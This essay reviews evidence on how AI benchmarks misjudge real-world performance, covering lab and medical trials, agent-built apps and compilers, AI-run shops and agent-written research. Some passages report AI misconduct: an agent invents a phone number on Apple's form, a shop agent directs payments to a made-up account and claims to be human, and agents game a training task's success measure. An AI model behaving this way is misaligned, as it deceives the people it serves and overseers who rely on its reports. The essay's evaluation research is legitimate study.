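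The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the difference was larger (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The P-values, 0.059 for everyone and 0.025 for regular attenders, may make these results look more certain than they are, because Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement and looked at several tasks. A test that also allowed for AI making people perform worse would roughly double both values.

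The LLM group also got further into the tasks and did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined data from all five tasks and estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. AI probably helped somewhat, mostly by getting people through steps they might not otherwise have reached.

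### Novices gained more on written tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on written and computer-based biology tasks, with a much clearer result. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025, and others had only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. In the laboratory trial's best task, growing cells, AI multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.8.

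Novices with AI scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 had outperformed most virologists. Without AI, novices scored 5.1% and experts scored 22.2%. Anyone looking only at that test could easily conclude that AI had raised novices to expert level.

Even on these tests, people using the models often scored lower than the models did alone. On one molecular biology benchmark, models alone scored 49.2%, but novices using them scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices with AI scored 27.8%, higher than the best model's 21.1%. Some participants had found questions from that exam online, which may have helped them. The study covered eight benchmarks, but its sample was small, because ten people answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions.

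The two biology studies used different people and tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of moving from a screen to a laboratory. But they involved models from the same period, and the gap is in the direction one would expect. A novice taking a written test only has to choose an answer, but a novice in a laboratory who has the right answer must still carry it out with unfamiliar equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and try again.

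### Poor users or poor advice?

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known which questions to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a skill that is hard to put into words. Over the eight weeks, LLM users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

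Lack of skill with AI may have contributed too. METR points out that 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although the models could have used pictures to help diagnose problems. Four hours of training may have been too little. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a benefit from heavier use.

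The models were also wrong more often than their benchmark scores might suggest. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND later analysed the transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only barrier (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

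This makes the laboratory trial less clear evidence about users than the medical one. Bean and colleagues also tested the models alone on the same scenarios, and the models nearly always identified the conditions correctly. In the laboratory trial, some of the shortfall came from users and some from models that could not do what the novices needed. Either problem would make a benchmark score misleading, but a better model would directly improve only the advice.

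### Newer models and more skilled users

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those in the trial, including on choices that the earlier models had got wrong. A repeat of the laboratory trial would therefore probably show a larger benefit, though the other barriers could still limit it. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that only 7% of an LLM group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. Their first forecast had been far too optimistic, and they may now have overcorrected, particularly as they made this forecast before the new analysis came out.

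No comparable randomised trial of either kind seems to have reported results for 2026 models yet. Newer medical tests mostly leave out the user. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested whether six leading models recommended an acceptable level of care in 60 written cases. They did so 81.8% of the time with structured questions and 78.7% when the questions used a patient's natural wording and the models could answer freely. Everyday language alone therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. When a description was sparse, however, the models' errors shifted towards recommending too little care, which fits the problem of missing facts in the Oxford-led trial.

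Even when tested without a user, a model can be unreliable in the cases that matter most. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* reports that, in one test, ChatGPT Health was 93% accurate on routine cases but recommended care that was too slow in 51.6% of emergencies.

One way to reduce the first loss is for the AI to ask the questions, as a doctor would. A Google chatbot did this with 98 real patients, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but the study took place at one hospital and had funding from Google's parent company. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients made better decisions than they would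 have without the chatbot.

The evidence on whether AI helps doctors is mixed, although they should be better at recognising good advice than users with less knowledge. Bean and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists with AI were no more accurate than those without it, and less accurate than the AI alone. The newer *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on skin problems, with 736 decisions in total. The researchers did not tell the doctors in advance that some of the model's answers were wrong. Access to the model made the doctors more accurate overall, but it also led them to accept some of its mistakes.

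## Long projects in real settings, where benchmarks can also understate AI

In the medical and laboratory trials, the model affected the result only through a person. Some researchers instead give an agent one long project in a real setting, with a generous budget, and then closely review what it did. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. Most comparisons with real work so far have found that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, but benchmarks can also understate it, because a typical one would have stopped agents partway through some of the projects they completed.

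### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations on five dimensions, none of which is decisive on its own. The table applies them to three projects.

| Dimension | iPhone app | C compiler | Office shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness: are there live users, services or platforms? | Yes, Apple's App Store | No, a sealed environment without internet access | Yes, real customers and money |
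| Complexity and duration: would it take a person days or weeks? | A simple app, but publishing one often takes days | Yes, much longer | Yes, it has no natural end |
| Number of tasks | One | One | One |
| Human intervention: may people help with incidental obstacles? | Yes, five times | Mostly by building tests and tools | Yes, throughout |
| Method: do evaluators study the agent's behaviour closely? | Yes, from full logs | Yes, alongside test results | Yes, alongside profits |

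For Kapoor and colleagues, whether a project counts as an evaluation also depends on its purpose. Anthropic's agents found security holes in the Firefox browser, but this doesn't count because the main aim was to fix Firefox.

### Publishing an iPhone app

In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple app and get it into the App Store. They were more interested in the steps after coding than in the code itself. The agent had to set up the certificates Apple requires, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in compliance questionnaires and submit the app for review. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code hosting and Apple's developer service.

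The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it, and Apple approved it. People stepped in five times. Four had little to do with the agent's ability. OpenClaw crashed once, Apple blocks automated clicks on some security dialogs, and a person had to approve the final release. The fifth was avoidable. The agent couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored key that let it check on the app without signing in.

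The logs also showed that the agent had entered a made-up phone number on Apple's form, taken from a range reserved for fiction. Nobody had noticed this during the run. The agent had asked for help with its login details, so it could have asked about the phone number too. The researchers had told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to make up the number.

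Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors, so approval was not a strict test of quality. Apple also raised no substantive objections, so the experiment can't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

Building and submitting the app cost about $25 of the roughly $1,000 total. The agent spent the rest checking every five minutes, for ten days, whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without prompting, it passed the checks to sub-agents and kept shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

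### How a benchmark could have missed this

A benchmark that required a published app but capped spending at $500 would have recorded a failure, even though the useful work cost $25. A benchmark that allowed no help would also have recorded a failure, because the agent could not have got past Apple's security dialogs alone. Benchmark builders can sometimes remove such obstacles in advance, but they can't watch hundreds of runs and step in each time one gets stuck for an irrelevant reason.

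A small budget can hide an agent's ability even when nothing goes wrong, because the agent may reach its spending limit before it has tried everything it could. This may help explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index rose after its budgets increased.

Most benchmarks also give an agent no guidance once it has started. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment from March 2026 in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex tried to train an AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents found ways to satisfy the measure of success without doing what the researchers wanted. With a person guiding it, Claude Code succeeded, and the trained model could do multi-step calculations that were not in its training data. An evaluation without guidance would not have shown that Claude Code could do this with help. Tests that reject valid code can also lower scores.

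A different kind of understatement comes from averaging. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would score 5% on a benchmark, but it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Whether the average or the best attempt matters depends on the use. Someone flooding the App Store with low-quality apps can submit 20 and let Apple pick out the acceptable ones, but a patient who gets 20 conflicting answers from a chatbot has no similar way to pick out the correct one.

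This is why Kapoor and colleagues treat the app as an early warning. Setting up the experiment took about eight hours of work and $50, but a spammer would have to do the setup only once. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write one from scratch. He had given the same project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any big real program.

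Opus 4.6 got much further. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code. The resulting compiler can compile Linux for three processor families, several widely used databases, and the game Doom. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler is still not a replacement for GCC, the standard free compiler that Carlini used for comparison. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a piece of start-up code that must fit within 32 kilobytes. The agents' version came to more than 60, so their compiler hands that part to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the faults, but new features and repairs often broke something that had worked.

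*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler tools, was generally impressed by the code. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that the first problem reported on the project's public page was that the compiler could not compile "Hello world", usually the first program a beginner writes. The reactions differ partly because the compiler was remarkable for an AI system in February 2026 but poor as a product.

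The agents wrote the compiler without step-by-step direction, but Carlini put most of his own effort into their working environment, especially the tests. At first, each agent worked on a different failing test, but compiling Linux was a single huge task, so all 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini's most important contribution was a program that compiled a random selection of most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and moving some of those back to GCC narrowed it down further. Each agent could then look for a different fault.

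The compiler project was therefore closer to the shared format than its size suggests. It was very long, but a program could check nearly every step, and GCC provided a working example of correct behaviour. The average session cost about $10, and agents typically took on one small problem at a time. METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, could be right for a single agent on a single task. It could still greatly understate what a team of agents can build when someone has divided the work into pieces that tests can check, though most firms don't have such tests for most of their work.

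### A shop that lost money, then recovered

An agent running a shop has to decide what to stock and whom to trust, with no test to check its decisions right away. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and answered customers' messages. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

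Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused to order harmful items, but the shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, and Claudius only noted the request. It bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a while, it told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up. Staff talked it into many discounts. It agreed to stop offering them but started again within days. It once claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand.

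Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on poor tools and instructions, and the second phase partly supported that explanation. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later 4.5, and had customer records, a web browser and a system that always displayed what each item had cost. It was instructed to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December, by which time the business also had machines in New York and London.

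So the first phase probably understated what an agent could do with better support. But the models and tools changed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The customers' behavior also changed, because Anthropic's staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager to impose financial discipline, but this helped less than the other additions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it was a poor check on them.

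The business still depended on human help. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It could not pay suppliers without a human check, and Anthropic wrote that the agents needed "a great deal of human support". So the improved profits came from a business where people did the physical work and stopped some of the worst decisions.

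### Larger shops and new businesses

In spring 2026, Andon Labs gave another Claude-based agent, Luna, a full-sized shop in San Francisco to run. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna interviewed and hired staff, although according to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Early on, Luna muddled work schedules and ordered too many candles, the latter according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

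Memory remained a problem. By August, one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed the worker only after being reminded of a policy it had written and forgotten. A month later, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) summarised a newspaper's account of a visit to the store, which had no customers and mounting losses. By contrast, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) described brisk early trade at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, though curiosity about an AI-run café may explain much of it.

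None of these shops was compared with a similar shop run by people, and new shops often lose money. Andon Labs' larger test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, also had no human-run businesses for comparison. In it, three of the strongest public models of late 2026 each started five real online businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help, and that all 15 lost money.

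| Model | Total sales, five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, including only $65 per business on advertising. Fable 5.2 finished second even though it found nearly all the customers. A ranking by profit after three days rewards an agent for doing very little. The rules also banned unsolicited sales messages, which many new businesses rely on. The test shows that these agents could set up businesses that real people sometimes bought from, but 77 hours is too short to judge whether any of the businesses would have become profitable.

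### Research questions without an answer key

The second set of results from the team behind the app experiment is less encouraging for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the main questions from two unpublished AI papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing power for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

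They chose these reviewers because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When one large AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that get in. Reviewers who have spent months on the same question are less likely to rate a paper highly by chance.

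The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach.

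A larger budget probably would not have helped these papers, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. More feedback might not have helped either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The usual reasons why benchmarks understate AI therefore don't explain this failure. The model's age doesn't explain it either, because Opus 4.8 is newer than the model that built the compiler and published the app.

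The scaffold might still have limited the agents' performance. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw nearly all the same problems. A flaw specific to OpenClaw is therefore a less likely cause, although a scaffold that forced an agent to reconsider its plan each day might work better than either.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also acknowledge that their known position on whether AI will soon improve itself could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views, and the collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on early conclusions. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail,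 and stronger models have come out since. The team plans to test more papers with newer models.

### What one run can establish

The app experiment proved that an agent could publish an app almost without help in early 2026. No later failure can undo that. But one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with any success rate above about 2.5%. To show that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, researchers would need about 59 successes in a row, because

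$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$$

That would cost around $59,000 for the app and $1.2 million for the compiler. A company deciding whether to let an agent publish its apps unsupervised needs this kind of evidence, while Apple needed only the single success to know it should prepare.

A single failure is also weak evidence about what is possible. Someone who judged AI shopkeepers by Claudius's first few months would have been wrong by the end of the year. The research failures are somewhat stronger evidence because they recurred with a second model and scaffold.

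The way projects are chosen makes it harder to generalise from either result. Researchers tend to pick work they expect to be just within reach, and companies have reason to publicise their successes. One Cloudflare engineer used Claude to rebuild most of a popular web framework, Next.js, in about a week for $1,100. Kapoor and colleagues note that this success was due in large part to existing tests and tools, so the same agent might do far worse on a framework without them. Anthropic is unusually frank about what went wrong with the compiler and the shop, but it is still reporting on its own model.

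It can be hard to tell how much an agent did itself. Kapoor and colleagues counted the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault, but a stricter evaluator might have counted it against the whole system. In the compiler project, a simple count of interventions would not show how much Carlini's GCC method helped. Full logs, which Kapoor and colleagues published, help outsiders judge. But the logs of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and even careful readers may miss a detail such as an invented phone number.

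Repeating a project with a later model does not fully solve these problems. The finished compiler is now public, so an agent with internet access could copy from it, and a newer model may have seen it in training. A shop's customers learn how to exploit its manager or lose interest in trying. Two runs of the same agent can also differ more than runs of different agents do, so these projects are a poor way to rank models or measure how fast they are improving.

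## Which design features the overstatement comes from

Six features of benchmarks could make them overstate real-world performance. The tasks are short, come with complete instructions and require no background knowledge. A program grades them, no human user takes part, and many are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Real work usually differs in several of these ways at once, so a poor result on real work doesn't show which difference matters. The most useful cases are those in which researchers changed only one feature.

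*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) removed details from the instructions for 381 programming tasks. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used 75 programming tasks in which a simulated user revealed the requirements a few at a time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI's results on thousands of tasks of different lengths.

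| Feature | Case that varies it | What stays the same | Error in the benchmark score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grading | Maintainers review code that passed its tests | Model, task and code | Too high by about 24 points | Strong |
| Automatic grading | People and an AI judge grade the same freelance projects | Model, task and files | Too high by 10 to 12 points | Strong |
| No background knowledge | Maintainers and newcomers do the same issues | Task | Too high, by an unknown amount | Moderate, from four issues |
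| Complete instructions | Researchers remove details from coding requests | Model, task and tests | Too high by about 6 points | Moderate, without the leading models |
| Complete instructions and no user | A simulated user reveals requirements gradually | Model, task and tests | Too high by 2 to 24 points | Moderate, without real users |
| No human user | Members of the public ask chatbots about medical cases | Model, case and answer key | Too high by about 60 points | Strong, but only for 2024 models |
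| No human help | People clear obstacles for an agent publishing an app | Nothing, as there was one run | Too low | Weak |
| Public tasks | Analysts recalculate time horizons without tasks whose solutions are public | Model and scaffold | Small for most models, but one horizon fell by 40% | Moderate |
| Short tasks | Workers rate AI on short and long tasks | Models and rating scale | Slightly too high | Weak |

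### Automatic grading

The evidence is strongest for automatic grading because the automatic and human scores are for the same piece of work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests. The model, instructions and task length were the same for both scores, so they can't explain the difference. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index provide the same kind of evidence outside programming.

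Better tests could remove part of this error. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in a simple scaffold fell from 70.6% to 54.4%. This 16-point drop suggests that much of METR's 24-point gap comes from faults that more thorough tests would catch, though one figure can't be subtracted from the other because they cover different problems and models. The rest of the gap probably comes from things that are hard to test, such as whether code is needlessly long.

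The error is also smaller when the goal is narrower. *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on repairing security flaws. Experts reviewed 100 repairs that had passed the tests and judged only 8 incomplete. By METR's adjusted figures, a little over 40% of passing changes were unfit to merge. The security experts only assessed whether each repair was complete, while METR's maintainers also considered whether they wanted the code in their project.

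### Missing instructions and background knowledge

Missing information has the next-best evidence among the features that affect what an agent can do alone. Instructions and background knowledge are hard to separate, because someone who knows a project can often fill in what a request leaves out. When METR gave outside contractors issues from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The issues were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from what the maintainers already knew. The test covered only four issues, though, and it measured how much background knowledge helps people, not AI models.

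Kim and colleagues compared the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with 718 requests that real users had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, users stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. The researchers then rewrote the benchmark problems to match the real requests and tested seven models on both versions, using the same hidden tests.

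All seven models did worse on the sparse requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.1 points for repairs and 3.7 for new features. Casual wording made no consistent difference, and neither did removing the steps for reproducing a fault. But removing the statement of how the program should behave lowered success on repairs by 8 points on average in the four models tested.

Part of this drop may be a grading error. Suppose a user writes that a program crashes on empty input but doesn't say whether it should return nothing or show a message. An agent might choose sensibly and still fail because the tests expect the other choice. A real user might accept either, or answer the agent's question about it. The study also left out the strongest models, which may be better or worse at guessing what users want.

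Raghavendra and colleagues let the agent ask questions of a simulated user, who started with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and added requirements until the agent had the whole task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had full instructions from the start, but 26.7% when it worked with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 21.3% to 18.8%. The differences between models are uncertain because there were only 75 tasks and each model ran once on the full instructions.

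The agents often failed even when they had the information they needed. When an AI model labelled the causes of 287 failures, about a third of the labels were for technical mistakes and another third were for requirements the agent had been told and then forgot. About 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault in the test. The simulated user was also deliberately fussy, but Raghavendra and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved only 29.3% of the tasks with a more neutral one, so the user's manner can't explain most of the drop.

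### The human user

The medical trial of chatbots isolates the effect of a human user well, because the researchers also tested the models alone on the same cases. The gap is by far the largest in the table, but unlike the others, it shows that the people using the models didn't benefit from much of the models' ability. It doesn't mean that the models were less able than their scores suggested.

Testing without people can also make scores too low, as it would have for the agent that published an iPhone app. Whether a person raises or lowers the result depends on how much skill their part requires. Clearing an obstacle takes little skill, but describing symptoms and choosing between diagnoses takes a lot.

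### Public tasks and contamination

Contamination means that a model has had access to a benchmark's answers, either in training or by finding them online during the test. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a subtler form, in which developers fit their scaffolds to a benchmark's quirks by tuning them on some of its tasks, without copying any answers. It keeps collecting new programming tasks because SWE-bench has been public since late 2023.

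Contamination can inflate scores on many benchmarks at once if they draw on the same public websites, though the size of the effect varies a lot. Leaving out tasks with public solutions made little difference to most models' time horizons but greatly shortened Claude Opus 4.6's. Contamination may not explain all of that drop, because removing tasks also changes the mix of those that remain.

Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation for the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions. A model that had memorised a project's original fix would tend to submit code the project had already accepted, which should help it with maintainers as well as tests and so narrow the gap.

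### Task length

There is a good theoretical reason to expect AI to do worse on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

But agents can often notice and repair mistakes, and long tasks also tend to be messier and involve more files than short ones. Even counting the steps is difficult. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run may be the result of failure rather than its cause.

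*InteractiveWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring length from a reference solution. Models succeeded less often on the longer of its 120 tasks, but the paper warns that this doesn't prove that length caused the failures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates length better by using simple artificial tasks that can be made longer. It acknowledges that success on such tasks is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks.

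Mertens and colleagues tested 41 models on more realistic work, using more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of what people do in their jobs. Workers with relevant experience gave over 60,000 ratings of whether a manager would accept a result without edits. They judged that 60% of the results would be accepted, and the rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. In about half of the job families, task length had no statistically significant effect.

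The curve fitted by Mertens and colleagues is much flatter than the one behind METR's time horizons. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on a task, its odds are 1.5 to 1. With METR's formula and a $\beta$ of 1, a task ten times as long cuts those odds to 0.15 to 1, or a 13% chance. On the flatter curve, the chance would still be about 53%, and would fall to 50% only when tasks took people roughly 100 hours.

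The comparison isn't quite fair, because an AI model had selected the survey's tasks as suitable for AI help, and the results were text. The task lengths were also workers' estimates, and random errors in them would make the curve look flatter than it is. Raters might have found more faults if they had needed to use the results in their own work. Still, success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall with project length either. Length seems to matter much more for some kinds of work than others, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of an error across many benchmarks.

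### What mathematics shows

Mathematics provides another test of whether length or difficulty is the main cause. In 2026, AI systems solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Such problems can take people years, but they are stated exactly. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits into one sentence but took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Proofs can also be checked, and a program can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. The solver doesn't need to know how a particular company works, and no customer has to act on the answer.

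Research mathematics shares most features of benchmarks, except that its problems are much harder and take people much longer. If difficulty or human working time were the main reason AI does worse outside benchmarks, AI should have done badly at these problems too.

The argument is stronger against difficulty as a source of the overstatement than against length. A proof that took years to find may be only a few pages long, so writing it may not require a long chain of dependent steps. A reliable check also lets researchers make many attempts and keep the one that works, so the results show that AI can solve such problems, but not how often it succeeds.

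The compiler that 16 agents wrote is better evidence about the effect of length, because the project was very long and tests could check nearly every step. By contrast, expert reviewers rejected both papers that agents wrote on open research questions. These projects differ in many ways, but AI did best where it could check its work.

That doesn't fully explain why models can be so uneven. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind notes that models can solve research-level mathematics problems and yet assert that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) also points out that formal checking generally works only where people can specify exactly what counts as correct. Much paid work doesn't meet that condition, which may affect how companies train models as well as how they test them.

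### How training could link the features

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times and a program marks each attempt. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This method requires a task with a clear starting point and a program that can detect success.

*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, states this as a rule. Each task has a starting state $E_0$, a finished state $E^*$ and a checking program $R$, which must satisfy

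$$R(E_0) = 0, \qquad R(E^*) = 1$$

The grading program has to fail the unfinished task and pass the finished one. The tests in SWE-bench Verified follow the same rule. A company can therefore use the same kind of task as a benchmark or as training material.

The demands of automatic marking and training could explain why these features go together. A program can mark a task only if someone has defined success in advance, which favours complete instructions. Training requires many attempts, so short, self-contained tasks are cheaper. A live user would add expense and make the marks less consistent. Models trained on many such tasks may improve at them faster than at other work, even if nobody trains on the benchmark itself. METR (2025) suggested this as a reason to expect higher scores on work that a program can mark.

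In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested part of the explanation by training small models on different prompts with different rewards. They trained one version on 5,000 mathematics prompts and used a program to check its answers. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended conversation prompts, with its answers scored by a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which answers people prefer. They also tested General-Reasoner, an existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects.

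| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a checking program | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable mathematics also improved conversation a lot, but the gains were much smaller than the reward model's, and General-Reasoner's much larger set of checkable questions did not close the gap. This supports the idea that other abilities lag behind when models are trained on checkable tasks.

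It is weaker evidence about useful work because the models were far smaller than the leading ones and another AI model judged the conversations. That judge may have favored the same qualities as the reward model, whether or not people would find them useful. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites related evidence from a study by Shibaev and colleagues, in which training for one coding benchmark brought only limited gains on others.

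### Can AI judges extend training to other work?

The last row of the table also supports the main counter-argument. The reward model was never given a correct answer, yet training with it improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training with a checking program. If AI judges can give useful marks for reports, designs and readable code, companies can train models on work that no simple program can check. METR accepts that the gap between tests and human review would then be less likely to remain a barrier.

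Researchers are also looking for ways to do without a judge. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns open-ended tasks such as summarising into a game in which models try to identify a hidden "spy" among the players. The spy's identity is known, so a program can mark the votes, and players also earn more when fewer others suspect them. The researchers hope that doing well in the game requires good summaries, though a model might find another way to win.

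AI judges will probably help more with some tasks than others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that, relative to how well they could answer the questions themselves, models were better at checking answers to Sudoku and mathematics problems than answers to factual questions. Checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it, so a model that doesn't know the answer will also be a poor judge.

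The Remote Labor Index's AI judge passed far more of the newer models' projects than people did. A company that trained a model on that judge's marks would reward many results that clients would reject, which could make the model's work look better without making it more useful. AI judges could narrow the gap, but only if their marks are closer to those of qualified people than this judge's were.

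### Two wider studies of validity

Desai, Truong and colleagues looked for effects of benchmark design across a much larger collection of tests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and left out eight whose results were saturated or unreliable. They used two ideas from the social sciences, convergent validity (tests of the same thing agree) and discriminant validity (tests of different things agree less closely).

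*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how each benchmark ranked the models. The rankings from reasoning tests agreed with those from knowledge tests about as closely as with one another, so the two kinds of test may not measure separate abilities. BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

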